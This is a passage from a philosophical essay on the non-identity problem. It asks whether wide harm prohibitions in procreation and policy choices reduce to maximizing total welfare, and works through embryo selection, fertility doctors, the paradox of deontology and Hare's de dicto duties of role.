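The result also covers people who already exist. They are their own counterparts, so their peaks are the same whichever policy we start from. Suppose that two existing people would each have 80 under A or B but only 65 under C, because C requires higher taxes. C now does 40 units of harm, while A still does 30 and B still does 20, so the government must choose B. B also has the highest total including the existing people, with 270 compared to 260 for A and 250 for C. The rule therefore gives a loss to the present generation the same weight as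 an equal gain to the future one.

So in same-number cases, "minimize harm" and "maximize total welfare" are the same instruction. They can differ when a choice changes how many people exist, because some people then have no counterpart in one of the outcomes.

Some philosophers state the same standard explicitly. Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that Ralf Bader's theory ranks populations of equal size by total welfare. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) formulates a version for choices with uncertain results: if two acts lead to the same expected number of people, we should choose the one with higher expected total welfare. Thomas suggests this principle for people who think it makes no difference whether an act changes who will exist.

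This result is a problem for someone who hoped to get a side constraint by appealing to harm, but it need not trouble Meacham, who writes that "something like utilitarianism may well be correct".

In *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, Harney (2023) identifies a further problem. Suppose that a woman who already exists would have a welfare of 70 under one policy and 40 under another. One new person would be born under the first policy, with a welfare of 40, and a different person under the second, with a welfare of 70. The second policy is worse for the woman and better for nobody who would exist under both. Harney argues that if only comparisons between people and their counterparts matter, the two policies must rank equally. The Harm Minimizing View gives this result, since each policy does 30 units of harm. If the person born under the second policy would have 75, the view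 requires that policy.

In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) discuss a challenge of this kind, that theories based on avoiding harm may require options that are worse for some people and better for none. The woman's case fits that description if, as Harney assumes, existing can't be better for someone than never existing.

A supporter of the Two-Tier View could reply by counting the woman's loss double. The second policy would then count as doing 60 units of harm and the first 35, so the government would have to choose the first. The choice would no longer depend only on total welfare. But the government would still have to choose whichever option scores best, so it would have no more freedom than before.

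### Harming and failing to benefit

The proof depends on counting every shortfall from a person's peak as harm. Many people would object that giving someone less than we could have given is not harming them. Meacham acknowledges in a footnote that we may intuitively distinguish preventing harms from providing benefits, and that theories focused on well-being typically do not.

Philosophers disagree about whether this distinction holds up when carefully defined. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In a case Johansson and Risberg discuss in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Otherwise Robin would have received them and been better off, so the account implies that Batman's decision harms him. Feit and Hanna accept this implication, while Bradley and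 Purves hold that the decision is harmless. Johansson and Risberg think each view has some merit and that it may be best to suspend judgement.

Johansson and Risberg are more confident about a second case. Batman owns two sets of clubs, one very good and one even better, and gives Robin the very good set. If he hadn't, he would have given Robin the better one. The comparative account again implies that he harms Robin, although Robin ends up much better off than with no clubs. They conclude that the account is mistaken. On their own analysis, to harm someone is simply to affect their well-being adversely, and the gift doesn't do that.

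The people under policy A are like Robin in the second case. Their lives are well worth living, and the government could instead have given better lives to other people. If the government harms no one by giving people lives at a welfare level of 50, then a ban on harm permits A and the argument for collapse fails.

But a defender of a wide prohibition can't easily use this reply, because it also implies that Clare did nothing wrong, since her early child merely gets less than another child could have had. Anyone who condemns her for that shortfall needs a reason to treat the shortfalls under A differently.

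One possible reason is that the shortfalls differ in size. Clare's child gets half of what was available, whereas each person under C is at most 10 points short. If shortfalls of 10 or less did not count as harms, the rule would permit C and forbid A and B. Raising the threshold to 20 would permit all three. Either threshold gives the government some freedom, but only by allowing shortfalls that the original rule counted as harms.

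### Changing the baseline

Meacham compares each person with the best that they or their counterparts could have had. A defender might use a less demanding baseline, such as the policy already in force. The table matches people by rank and, for each baseline, lists the policies under which nobody falls below it.

| Baseline | Permitted policies |
|---|---|
| A (50, 50) | A and C |
| B (70, 40) | B |
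| C (60, 60) | C |
| The peaks (70, 60) | None |

If the baseline is one of the available policies, the government can always comply by choosing that policy. With A as the baseline, it can comply by choosing either A or C. The rule then works much more like an ordinary side constraint.

The drawback is that a bad baseline permits bad policies. If the policy in force would leave both future people at 10, continuing it would break no rule. In Parfit's example, a community already following the cheaper policy could keep it for that reason alone. A baseline of B would instead forbid C, even though C has the higher total and leaves nobody below 60, because the best-off person would have 60 instead of 70.

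Measuring harm against what would have happened otherwise doesn't help much. In another of Johansson and Risberg's cases, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he hadn't sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. So on the counterfactual comparative account, he does no harm. A minister could excuse a disastrous energy policy in the same way, by truthfully pointing out that the cabinet would otherwise have adopted a worse one.

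This baseline can also change from one option to the next. Johansson and Risberg borrow a case from Erik Carlson in which Batman can press any of four buttons. The first would leave him very well off, the second slightly less so, the third very badly off, and the fourth even worse. If he presses the second, he would otherwise have pressed the first, and if he presses the third, he would otherwise have pressed the fourth. So pressing the second button harms him and pressing the third does not, although the third leaves him far worse off. A rule against harm in this sense would steer him toward the third button.

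The philosopher Alastair Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from the difficulty of choosing a baseline. According to *Some Acts Really Harm*, which argues against him, Norcross thinks that the basic facts are only about how an act compares with particular alternatives, and that no act harms anyone apart from such a comparison. If he is right, people who propose a wide prohibition can't get a baseline from the meaning of "harm", so they have to name one and defend it on moral grounds.

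### A minimum level of welfare

A fixed threshold removes the need for a baseline. If every future person must have a welfare of at least 45, the government may choose A or C but not B. Raising the threshold to 55 permits only C, and raising it to 65 forbids all three. As with the embryos, a low enough threshold permits more than one option.

However, the rule ignores differences above the threshold. If the threshold is 45, the government may choose A even though C would give both people better lives without making anyone worse off. The rule also forbids B, which has a higher total than A, because one person under B is at 40.

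A fixed threshold also treats Sarah and Clare the same, since each has a child who will live to forty. Adding "if a better-off child is available", as in the British rule on embryos, distinguishes the two cases, but only if the threshold falls between the lifespans of the two children Clare might have. If it is thirty years, she is still permitted to conceive the early child.

A related approach sets the threshold where a person's condition becomes bad in itself. On what Johansson and Risberg call the causal account, an act harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, whatever would otherwise have happened. Someone who holds this view can condemn the cheaper policy in Parfit's example for injuring people in floods, even though those people would not otherwise have existed. The view gives no objection to A, where nobody's life is bad. But Johansson and Risberg point out that painless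 killing normally puts nobody in an intrinsically bad state, so if "bad" means intrinsically bad, the account implies that such killing does no harm. The government could then be blamed for harming people if its policy caused a heat wave that made them ill, but not if the heat wave killed them painlessly in their sleep.

### Counting only what the government does

Ordinary side constraints restrict what people do much more than what they allow to happen. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) argues that there is a stronger moral reason against doing harm than against merely allowing it.

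To apply this to the three policies, we need to know what causes the welfare levels. Suppose that under B, waste from a power plant poisons one person, whose welfare is 40 when it would otherwise have been 60. Under A, nobody suffers such an injury, but the government spends less on public health than under C, so both people end up at 50. A ban on doing harm forbids B but permits A and C, so the government can comply and still choose between two policies.

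However, the ban now makes little use of the wide comparison. The objection to B is that the government poisoned someone, which we can explain without mentioning anyone who might have existed instead. Unruh's account separates two ways of harming. An act can make a difference to whether someone ends up in a harmed condition, or it can causally contribute to that condition. Either gives us a moral reason against the act. B contributes to the poisoning even if the victim would never have existed under another policy, and the account handles both leaks and floods well for this reason.

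It deals less well with Clare, who doesn't give her child the disease in the way the plant poisons its victim. A ban on doing harm condemns her only if creating a child with a shorter life counts as doing harm. But the government that chooses A also helps create people with less welfare than others could have had. If that also counts as doing harm, A is forbidden again, and so is C.

The distinction also doesn't by itself make allowing harm permissible. Unruh claims that the reason against doing harm is stronger, which leaves some reason against allowing it. Nothing in the example favors A over C, so even a weak reason would favor C. A defender who wants the government to be free to choose A must add that these weaker reasons don't create duties.

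### One person at a time

If we add up shortfalls, many small losses can outweigh one large one. Suppose policy D gives ten people a welfare of 60 and one person 30, while policy E gives ten people 55 and one person 45. D does 15 units of harm, all to the worst-off person. E does 50 units, because ten people each get 5 less than they would under D. The Harm Minimizing View therefore requires D. Someone might object that no one under E has nearly as strong a complaint as the person at 30 has under D.

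Parfit discusses a theory that suits this objection, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. If people can reject a principle only when it is worse for them, contractualism doesn't forbid any of the three energy policies. Nobody under A would have been better off under C. The people C would have created can't object either, since they never exist. As Pummer puts it in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, there are no "ghostly" complaints against failing to create happy people.

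To base a wide prohibition on individual complaints, we have to let each person who will exist complain about being worse off than a replacement. We can then compare the largest complaint under each policy, which is 15 under D and 5 under E. The government should therefore choose E, even though its total welfare is lower. On this view, avoiding harm does not always require maximizing total welfare.

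A rule that requires the government to choose the policy whose largest complaint is smallest is still a maximizing rule, and it does not restore freedom of choice. The largest complaint is 20 under A, 20 under B and 10 under C, so the government must choose C.

The complaints themselves are also questionable. A person at 50 under A might say that the government could have created someone at 70 instead. It is hard to see this as a complaint on their own behalf, since they would not have received the extra 20 points. Harney calls such views "pseudo person-affecting" because the loss they describe is not a loss for any particular individual. This objection is more damaging to a theory based on complaints, because a complaint has to belong to somebody, than to one that adds up shortfalls. The total shortfall can be treated as a measure of how badly an option compares with the others.

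### Choosing among forbidden options

Comparing policies two at a time can also forbid every option. Suppose three different people will exist under each of these policies, again with no one existing under more than one.

| Policy | Best-off | Middle | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| Q | 95 | 60 | 45 |
| R | 85 | 75 | 40 |

In a choice between P and Q, the largest complaint against P is 15, from the best-off person, and the largest against Q is 10, from the worst-off, so Q is better. In a choice between Q and R, the middle person has a complaint of 15 against Q, and nobody has a complaint above 10 against R, so R is better. But in a choice between R and P, the worst-off person has a complaint of 15 against R, and the largest complaint against P is 10, so P is better. Each policy is worse than one of the others, so a ban on choosing a policy when a better one is available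 would forbid all three.

Thomas describes a similar circle for harm-minimizing views in choices that affect how many people exist. If only unbeaten options were permissible, people would often face moral dilemmas in which every option is wrong. Thomas instead adapts the "beatpath" method from voting theory, which takes chains of victories into account. Here Q beats P, P beats R, and R beats Q, all by equal margins, so the method treats the three policies as tied.

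The strict ban forbids all three of the original energy policies, but the government still has to do something. The ban therefore also needs a further rule, since it doesn't even rank C above A, though C is better for both future people. Several such rules are possible, and they give different answers.

| If the ban forbids every policy, then… | Permitted policies |
|---|---|
| Choose any of them | A, B and C |
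| Leave as few people as possible below their replacements | B and C |
| Avoid any policy that does worse than another at some rank and better at none | B and C |
| Make the largest shortfall as small as possible | C |
| Make the total shortfall as small as possible | C |

Letting the government choose freely when every policy is forbidden has a strange consequence. When A and C are the only policies, the ban forbids A. Adding B makes all three forbidden, so the government may choose any of them, including A. A government that wanted to choose A could make it permissible by drawing up B.

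Counting the people who fall short doesn't measure the size of each shortfall. B and C tie because each leaves one person below their replacement, but the shortfall is 20 points under B and 10 under C. The count would stay the same if the worst-off person under B had 1 point instead of 40.

Perhaps the most promising rule for someone who wants to keep a side constraint is to avoid only policies that do worse than an alternative at some rank and better at none. This rules out A, which nobody could defend on the ground that it helps somebody, and lets the government choose between B's higher peak and C's equality. But the rule is very weak when a policy affects many people. If a policy would raise a million people from 40 to 80 and lower the best-off person from 90 to 89, the government could still reject it. With only one future person, the rule becomes as strict as a maximizing rule, because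 any option except the best is worse for that person, so the couple with ten embryos would again have to implant the one at 80.

The rules that minimize shortfalls don't have these gaps, but they permit only C. The strict ban forbids every policy whenever no single policy is best at all ranks, so a government that kept the ban and adopted one of these rules as a fallback would use the fallback to choose a policy in most of its decisions.

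## Creating one worse-off child to stop five others from being created

In the energy policy story, the government was the only agent. When several people make choices about who will exist, a wide prohibition could mean that each of them must not create a person who is worse off than someone they could have created instead, or that all of them must keep the number of such people low. These readings conflict when someone can create one such person to stop others from creating several.

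Suppose six doctors at a fertility hospital each have one couple to treat. Each couple has two embryos and has left the choice between them to the doctor. One embryo would become a person with a lifetime welfare of 80, and the other would become a person with a lifetime welfare of 40. Five of the doctors are going to implant the 40 embryo because it is slightly easier to thaw. The sixth doctor, whose appointment comes first, has complained to the director. The director ignores complaints but will take over the remaining cases and implant the 80 embryos if any doctor implants a 40 embryo.

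| Her choice | Her couple's child | The other five children | Total welfare | Breaches of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant the 80 | 80 | 40 each | 280 | 5 |
| Implant the 40 | 40 | 80 each | 440 | 1 |

If everyone must minimize breaches, she must implant the embryo whose child would have a welfare of 40, but a side constraint forbids this. Each of the six possible breaches would leave a child 40 points below the replacement, so they are equally serious, as Portmore's definition of a constraint requires.

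Meacham's Harm Minimizing View also implies that she should implant the 40. It even implies that this choice is harmless, because we can pair the child she creates with one of the children at 40 whom her colleagues would have created, while implanting the 80 does 160 units of harm. So anyone who wants a constraint here has to say that a child's replacement is the other child the same couple could have had, not just anyone who would have existed in the other outcome.

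### The paradox of deontology

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Some of these prohibitions are easy to explain. In *Are deontological constraints irrational?*, Michael Otsuka considers sending a worker to certain death to repair a fault disrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match to a billion viewers. We can forbid this because a life matters more than any amount of entertainment. But that reason doesn't explain why we should forbid killing one person to stop five other killings, because lives are at stake on both sides.

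*The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) traces the familiar form of the problem to Nozick, who asked whether it was irrational to accept a constraint instead of a goal of minimizing violations of it. *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (Scheffler 1985) asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" Hurley (2013) describes an agent who could violate one person's rights to prevent two other agents from each violating someone else's. The doctor's case has the same structure. Each agent would commit one violation, so nobody can object that a single act with five victims is only one violation.

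Scheffler thinks the puzzle comes from a principle that we also use outside ethics. If we accept that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to choose that option, other things being equal. A theory on which certain acts are objectionable seems to imply that fewer of them would be preferable, yet a constraint sometimes requires us to let more of them happen.

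The philosopher Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the paradox by questioning whether the outcome with fewer violations is better. She thinks we can compare outcomes when we are free to choose between them out of benevolence, as when rescuers could save either a small group or a large one. But when justice forbids an act, she thinks the claim that it would lead to a better outcome has no clear sense. Scheffler replies that we can state the paradox without comparing whole outcomes. We only have to count the violations and agree that it would be preferable if nobody committed any.

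Foot's answer would be awkward for defenders of a wide prohibition anyway, because their rule compares how people would fare in different outcomes. If we can say that the sixth doctor would give her couple a better-off child by implanting the 80, we can also say that the other five couples would have better-off children if she implanted the 40.

### Responsibility for one's own acts

Many replies to the paradox appeal to each agent's special responsibility for their own conduct. In the simplest version, the doctor and each of her colleagues have the moral goal of not breaking the rule themselves. The doctor achieves hers by implanting the 80. Since nobody has the goal of keeping the total number of breaches low, it is not irrational for her to let her colleagues break the rule.

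Scheffler objects that if it doesn't matter from any moral point of view whether people break the rule, it is hard to explain why the doctor, or anyone else, should obey it when breaking it would suit them. Egoists, who think that each person should pursue their own greatest advantage, don't face this problem because they judge acts only by the agent's interests. Most people who believe in moral constraints do face it, since they also judge acts from a wider point of view.

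The objection is particularly strong against a wide prohibition based on Parfit's Wide Principle, because that principle counts against each colleague's act exactly as much as against the doctor's.

Ulrike Heuer denies that we have reasons to prevent rights violations as such. According to Bruns, Heuer argues that the moral worth of an act depends on the agent's reasons for doing it, and that since we can't make other people act for the right reasons, their doing so can't be a direct goal of ours. If Heuer is right, the number of breaches by the doctor's colleagues gives her no reason to implant the 40. But she may still have a reason to care how the other five children fare, and implanting the 40 would raise total welfare by 160.

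Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, bases constraints on the agent's relation to each person affected. Suppose a sadist has pushed a trolley toward five people, and you could stop it only by pushing a bystander in front of it. The bystander could complain that you killed them, but the five could complain only that you didn't save them, because the sadist would have killed them. Steuwer thinks the bystander's complaint is more serious, so you shouldn't push. This argument would protect the child of the doctor's couple only if a child could complain about a choice it owes its existence to, and many philosophers deny that it could.

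*Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* challenges the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In its example, Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital quickly. It seems she may drive past Wilfred and let him die if he is lying injured by the road, but may not run him over if he is stuck on a narrow bridge. Yet Wilfred loses just as much either way and has no obvious reason to care how he dies, so it is hard to see why Maria must give up her life in one case and not the other. Likewise, a child at 40 has the same life whichever doctor implanted the embryo. The objection does not apply to practical justifications, such as the benefits of dividing responsibility. A hospital might work better if each doctor looked after her own patients, but that would justify the rule by its results.

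Bruns raises a related worry, which he calls the "value paradox". Even if an agent can care most about her own violations without inconsistency, doing so seems morally inappropriate when she could prevent many more violations of the same kind.

The doctor's role offers a more promising reason for her to focus on her own acts. Hare connects concern for whoever turns out to be "my child" with the duties of certain roles, and a doctor may have duties to the couple she is treating that she doesn't have to her colleagues' patients. But constraints based on special commitments tend to be weaker than constraints against killing or torture. Bruns points out that even if we may not break one promise to prevent several others from being broken, it is less obvious that we may not break one to prevent two killings. Similarly, the doctor's duty to the couple might forbid her from implanting the 40 to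 prevent five comparable choices, but allow it if that were the only way to save a life.

### Adding "yourself" to the rule

Whatever its justification, a wide prohibition can be agent-relative. It can forbid each person to create a child who will be worse off than an available replacement. This rule uses the same comparison as before, but it forbids the doctor to implant the 40, even to stop her colleagues. So a rule can use the wide comparison without being agent-neutral, that is, without giving everyone the same goal.

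The word "yourself" doesn't give the agent more options, though. The table applies four rules to the doctor's choice and to the couple with ten embryos, the best of which scored 80. It assumes that the couple's choice doesn't affect what anyone else does.

| Rule | What the doctor must implant | What the couple may implant |
|---|---|---|
| Do not yourself create a child worse off than an available replacement | The 80 | 80 |
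| Do not yourself create a child more than 10 points worse off than an available replacement | The 80 | 70, 71, 74, 77, 79 or 80 |
| Minimize the number of children whom anyone creates worse off than an available replacement | The 40 | 80 |
| Minimize the number of children whom anyone creates more than 10 points worse off than an available replacement | The 40 | 70, 71, 74, 77, 79 or 80 |

The strict rule with "yourself" passes the one-against-five test but still permits the couple only one embryo. Like egoism, it is a maximizing rule that each agent applies to their own choices. An egoist won't give up any personal advantage to help others pursue theirs, but egoism still requires the egoist to choose whatever is most advantageous.

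By contrast, the rule to minimize the number of children who fall more than 10 points short lets the couple choose among six embryos but requires the doctor to commit one breach to prevent five. She must therefore do what a side constraint forbids, even though the rule doesn't generally require people to have the best-off child they can.

### One breach now or five later

If the rule is agent-relative, the doctor should not break it to stop her colleagues from breaking it. It is less clear what she should do if she would commit all the breaches herself.

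Suppose that last week she switched the labels on five couples' embryos, so that other clinics will implant 40s this month, believing they are 80s. She now regrets this, but nobody believes her confession. The clinics will check their embryos only if she implants a 40 herself today and an inspector notices. Should she implant the 40?

The question arises because she can no longer decide against the five later implantations. If she merely planned to implant five 40s next month, she could implant the 80 today and change her plans. Steuwer makes the general point that an agent can't claim that harming someone now is necessary to prevent harm she could later choose not to cause.

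Frances Kamm's Guilty Agent case raises the same problem about killing. You have planted a bomb that will kill five people. You then realize that this was wrong, but the only way to save them is to shoot a sixth person and put the body over the bomb. If your goal is to kill as few people as possible, you should shoot. Most philosophers who write about such cases assume that the constraint still forbids shooting.

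Kamm explains constraints by the high moral status of the person whom the agent would kill. That person is inviolable, regardless of whether the agent or somebody else would commit the other killings. She imagines the potential victim saying, "I am simply the first person with this status that you came up against". This explanation is hard to extend to a wide prohibition. Sarah, who could not have had a longer-lived child, did nothing wrong by having one who would live to forty. So creating someone with that kind of life can't by itself violate their status.

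Christa Johnson's *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) defends constraints that are relative to times as well as to agents. On this view, the doctor should be concerned with what she does now, and she should implant the 80. According to Steuwer, Johnson argues that any reason to make constraints relative to agents is also a reason to make them relative to times. Steuwer disagrees, because different people have separate lives, while a person is equally responsible for every part of their own life. Citing Otsuka, among others, Steuwer also objects that a difference of a moment has no moral importance, yet the bomber may not shoot however short the interval is.

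Heuer accepts the conclusion that most philosophers try to avoid, arguing that the Guilty Agent is choosing between killing one person and killing five, and that in such a choice we may be allowed to count the numbers. Nicolas Côté goes further in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* (2021). He argues that people have a duty to commit fewer rights violations when this is necessary to avoid committing more, at least as serious, later. Côté derives this duty from widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice.

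An example shows why consistency might matter. Suppose the doctor learns on Sunday that she will break the rule either once on Monday or five times by Friday, with no way to avoid both. She would probably prefer to break it once. If she then refuses on Monday, she ends up breaking it five times, which is the plan she had rejected, although she has learned nothing new. A defender of constraints could reply that she shouldn't have preferred the plan with one breach, because it begins with a forbidden act.

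Steuwer agrees with Kamm that the bomber may not shoot, but for a different reason. The bomber has already planted the bomb, so the choice now is between killing one person and allowing five to die. The bomber owes the five special help because he endangered them, but this doesn't permit killing someone else. Steuwer thinks we should ask what to do now, and that asking how many people we will have killed is too much like keeping score of our own moral record.

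However, Steuwer doesn't extend this argument to objects. If you have planted a bomb that will destroy five Magritte paintings, it seems permissible to shield them with an equally great Monet, because you don't owe it to any of the paintings to leave it intact. This matters for a wide prohibition because, on Parfit's account, the child at 40 is not a victim, so the doctor might not owe it to anyone to implant the 80. If she doesn't owe it to anyone, her choice is more like the one about the paintings, and on Steuwer's argument she could probably implant one 40 to undo her five earlier breaches.

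In the one-against-five test, an agent-relative rule still forbids the doctor to commit one breach to stop her colleagues, even if Heuer and Côté are right that people may or must minimize their own breaches over time. But if they are right, the rule leaves her less free than an ordinary constraint would, because she may have to commit one breach to avoid committing several others.

### Turning constraints into goals

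Consequentialists rank outcomes and hold that we ought to bring about the best one available. Their rankings are usually agent-neutral. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains, this means everyone has reason to achieve a valuable outcome, whether or not it comes about through their own acts. A constraint on the doctor's conduct seems incompatible with such a theory.

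"Consequentializing" removes the apparent conflict by changing how outcomes are ranked. In the method Portmore (2007) describes in *Consequentializing moral theories*, a consequentialist takes every factor that is relevant to whether an act is right under a non-consequentialist theory and treats it as relevant to how good the outcome is. The consequentialist can then reach the same verdicts by telling people to bring about the best outcome.

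For example, we could let each agent score outcomes with this formula:

score = −100 × (the agent's own breaches) − (other people's breaches)

If the doctor implants the 80, her colleagues commit five breaches and the score is −5. If she implants the 40, she commits one breach and they commit none, so the score is −100. Under the formula, she should therefore implant the 80, which the constraint also requires. Each colleague would rank the same outcomes differently, because the heavy penalty applies to their own breach instead of hers.

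The number 100 determines when the constraint is overridden. If implanting the 80 would lead to 101 breaches by other people, the formula would require the doctor to implant the 40. A larger penalty would make the constraint stricter.

We can represent the rival views about time in the same way. In the switched-labels case, the formula gives −500 if the doctor does nothing and −100 if she implants a 40 today, so she should break the rule once, as Côté's duty also requires. To get Johnson's result, we can apply the heavy penalty only to a breach the agent commits now. The score for doing nothing then rises to −5, and the doctor should implant the 80.

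Portmore argues that this procedure works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* notes that Campbell Brown disagrees, and suggests that the more important question is whether we should redescribe theories this way even if we can. One drawback, which Emet observes in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, is that agent-relative rankings give up the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* instead proposes keeping value agent-neutral and assessing outcomes from a first-person perspective.

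Whichever side is right, a prohibition doesn't collapse just because it can be redescribed in this way. Otherwise an ordinary rule against murder would collapse too, because we could describe it as telling each person to minimize their own murders. People who obey that rule can still choose among countless actions, all of which keep their murders at zero.

The same is true of a wide prohibition with a 10-point margin. The couple can implant any of six embryos without breaching it, so all six score 0 and the formula permits all of them. Obeying the rule maximizes a score but leaves the couple as free as before. A wide prohibition amounts to a demand to maximize welfare only if it rules out every option except those that are best for welfare.

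We also have to specify whose welfare is to be maximized. The strict rule with "yourself" permits exactly the same choices as a rule to have the best-off child available to you, so for a couple choosing an embryo it does collapse into a maximizing rule. But it isn't equivalent to maximizing total welfare, because it requires the doctor to implant the embryo with welfare 80, which leaves the six children with a total of 280 instead of 440.

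## A safety official whose rules change who gets hurt

Many defenses of constraints, including Steuwer's, rest on a victim's claim. Violating a wide prohibition on harm has no obvious victim, since Clare's early child would otherwise never have existed. Some philosophers reply that the claim belongs to whoever turns out to occupy a certain position, such as "my child" or "a future person".

Hare defends a view of this kind in "Voices From Another World". One of his examples, which Räsänen recounts in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (2023), involves drivers instead of children. Tess is a state safety officer who regulates air bags, crumple zones and other features that protect people in car crashes. She notices that people aren't wearing seat belts and brings in tough new rules. A year later, she finds that crash injuries have become less severe.

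Then someone asks Tess, "What makes you think that you have been doing your job?" Crashes depend on split-second timing, and a driver who spends five seconds fumbling with a belt clip reaches every junction five seconds later. If Tess had made seat belts illegal instead, most of last year's victims would not have had an accident. Other people would have crashed in their place and suffered worse injuries.

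Hare thinks Tess has clearly done a good job. She made things worse for most of the particular people who crashed, but her job was to make things better for accident victims de dicto, whoever they turned out to be.

### From drivers to children

Hare's argument extends this verdict to parents:

1. Tess's role makes it appropriate for her to be partial to accident victims and to let concern for their health guide what she does.
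2. She acts on this concern by making the people who crash healthier than the people who would otherwise have crashed.
3. A parent's role makes it appropriate to be partial to her own children in the same way.
4. So a parent should make whoever is her child better off than whoever would otherwise have been her child.

Clare does the opposite if she conceives early. The argument depends on her role, because de dicto improvements often don't matter. *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem* (Harrington 2022) discusses several of Hare's examples. If I befriend someone with cancer, "my newest friend" becomes less healthy than if I hadn't, but that is no reason to avoid the friendship. Zsa Zsa boasts that she keeps her husband young by getting a new one every five years. Parfit complained that a general can't claim credit for helping "his army" by joining the winning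 side mid-battle. The general's duty is to the soldiers he already commands, and Zsa Zsa's is to the man she married.

Boonin objects that "make things better for the accident victims" could mean either that the victims should lose less from their accidents or that they should end up in better health. Suppose Tess could redirect a crash from a frail driver, whose health would fall from 70 to 65, to a fit one, whose health would fall from 100 to 85. "The victim" would end up healthier, but the loss would be three times as large. Boonin thinks Tess should care about the loss. But Clare's early child loses nothing by being conceived, so Clare doesn't violate a duty to reduce losses.

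Räsänen replies with a case about Lisa, a water inspector who has to send infected water to one of two districts. In the rich district, the health of those who fall ill would drop from 100 to 90. In the poor district, it would drop from 80 to 75. If Lisa does nothing, everyone in both districts will eventually fall ill. Räsänen thinks she should choose the rich district, although the loss there is twice as large, because the victims there would end up healthier than those in the poor district. But we can reach the same verdict by giving priority to people who are already badly off, without comparing possible victims with one another. Everyone in both districts exists whatever Lisa does.

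Boonin also describes a doctor new to a town who has twice as many applicants as she can accept. If she should make things de dicto better for "my patients", she should apparently accept the healthiest applicants. Räsänen answers that the doctor is distributing benefits, while Lisa is protecting people from harm. Räsänen thinks creating people is more like Lisa's case, because we care more about avoiding miserable lives than about creating happy ones. This answer doesn't help much with Clare's case, because her early child would have forty good years.

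A simpler answer is that the doctor's duty to her patients begins when she accepts them, so it doesn't govern whom she accepts. But a mother's duty to her child might likewise begin only when there is a child. Hare's supporters have to say that someone who plans to conceive already has a parent's duties. We do expect people who are trying to conceive to avoid heavy drinking, but that is for the sake of the child they will have, not to give them a different child.

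### What the official may do and what she must achieve

Even if Hare is right about roles, a role can come with either a constraint or a goal. Suppose Tess also licenses new cars, and forty of the fifty models she is reviewing pass a crash test. Her instructions might be "Do not approve unsafe cars". She can then approve any of the forty, or none. If a manufacturer offers to repair five dangerous models already on the road in return for her approval of one that failed, she must refuse, even if accepting would prevent more injuries. This rule is a side constraint by all three tests.

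If her instructions are "Reduce injuries as far as possible", she has to accept the offer. She also has much less freedom in the rest of her work, because she must find the regulations that prevent the most injury. For example, a speed limit of ten miles an hour would probably prevent more injuries than any rule about seat belts.

Both sets of instructions protect whoever turns out to be in the car, so a de dicto duty doesn't have to be a duty to maximize. Hare's verdict about Tess doesn't require her to have found the best possible rules either. Her rules made injuries less severe than they would otherwise have been, and she has presumably done her job even if higher fines would have reduced them further. Her baseline is the situation she started with. A couple choosing among ten embryos has no similar starting point, because no child of theirs will exist by default. A rule for parents based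 on Tess's duty would therefore need a baseline from somewhere else.

How we count the victims also matters. Suppose 100 people a year crash and lose an average of 20 points of welfare each. If a new road layout caused another 900 people to have minor collisions and lose one point each, the average loss would fall to 2.9 points. The victims would be better off on average, but only because Tess had caused more people to be hurt. Her job makes more sense as a duty to reduce injuries than as a duty to improve the condition of whoever is a victim.

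### Claims that belong to a type of person

Martin points out in *Navigating Nonidentity* (2024) that Hare doesn't assume that a parent who breaches a de dicto obligation wrongs the particular child she has. Rahul Kumar does claim this. He starts from Scanlon's contractualism, on which moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject. We can work out what employers owe employees without knowing who they are. An employer who breaks one of these principles wrongs the particular person who works for him, because that person fits the description "employee".

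Kumar thinks the same is true of future people. A parent owes certain things to "my child", whichever child that turns out to be. If she doesn't provide them, she wrongs the child she has, even though that child would not otherwise have existed. Scanlon himself has suggested that the objections that count are those anyone in a certain position would have, though he adds that he has no worked-out view on this.

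Martin argues that this proposal could mean two things. An objection to a principle has an owner and a content. For example, if a principle would harm me, I own the objection, and its content is that I would be harmed. Kumar could mean either that the type itself owns the objection, or that a particular person owns an objection about how people of her type would fare.

If objections can belong to types of person, then the type "future person" can have grounds to reject a policy of using up natural resources, even though no particular future person would be better off without the policy. Martin replies that reasons always belong to persons. Scanlon asks us to think about general standpoints because we can't know every individual's circumstances, and the standpoints are supposed to represent those individuals. If we discover that an actual employee's reasons are quite different from those we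 ascribed to employees in general, we should consider hers, because contractualism is supposed to tell us what we owe to each other, not what we owe to types.

Kumar compares moral principles to laws, which also apply to people under general descriptions. A defender could add that principles need to be public and predictable, so an employer can't renegotiate safety rules with each new employee. This explains why we should follow general principles, but it doesn't show that a type can have a complaint. Martin also suspects that morality differs from law in this respect, and that the interests of the actual individuals have to be decisive in morality.

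Alternatively, a particular future person might object that people of her type would have been better off under another policy. Martin replies that, for Scanlon, a person can object only on her own behalf. She can object to a theme park replacing the Grand Canyon because she would no longer be able to enjoy the canyon, but not because it is valuable in itself. Similarly, a future person who complains that somebody else would have had a better life is not objecting on her own behalf.

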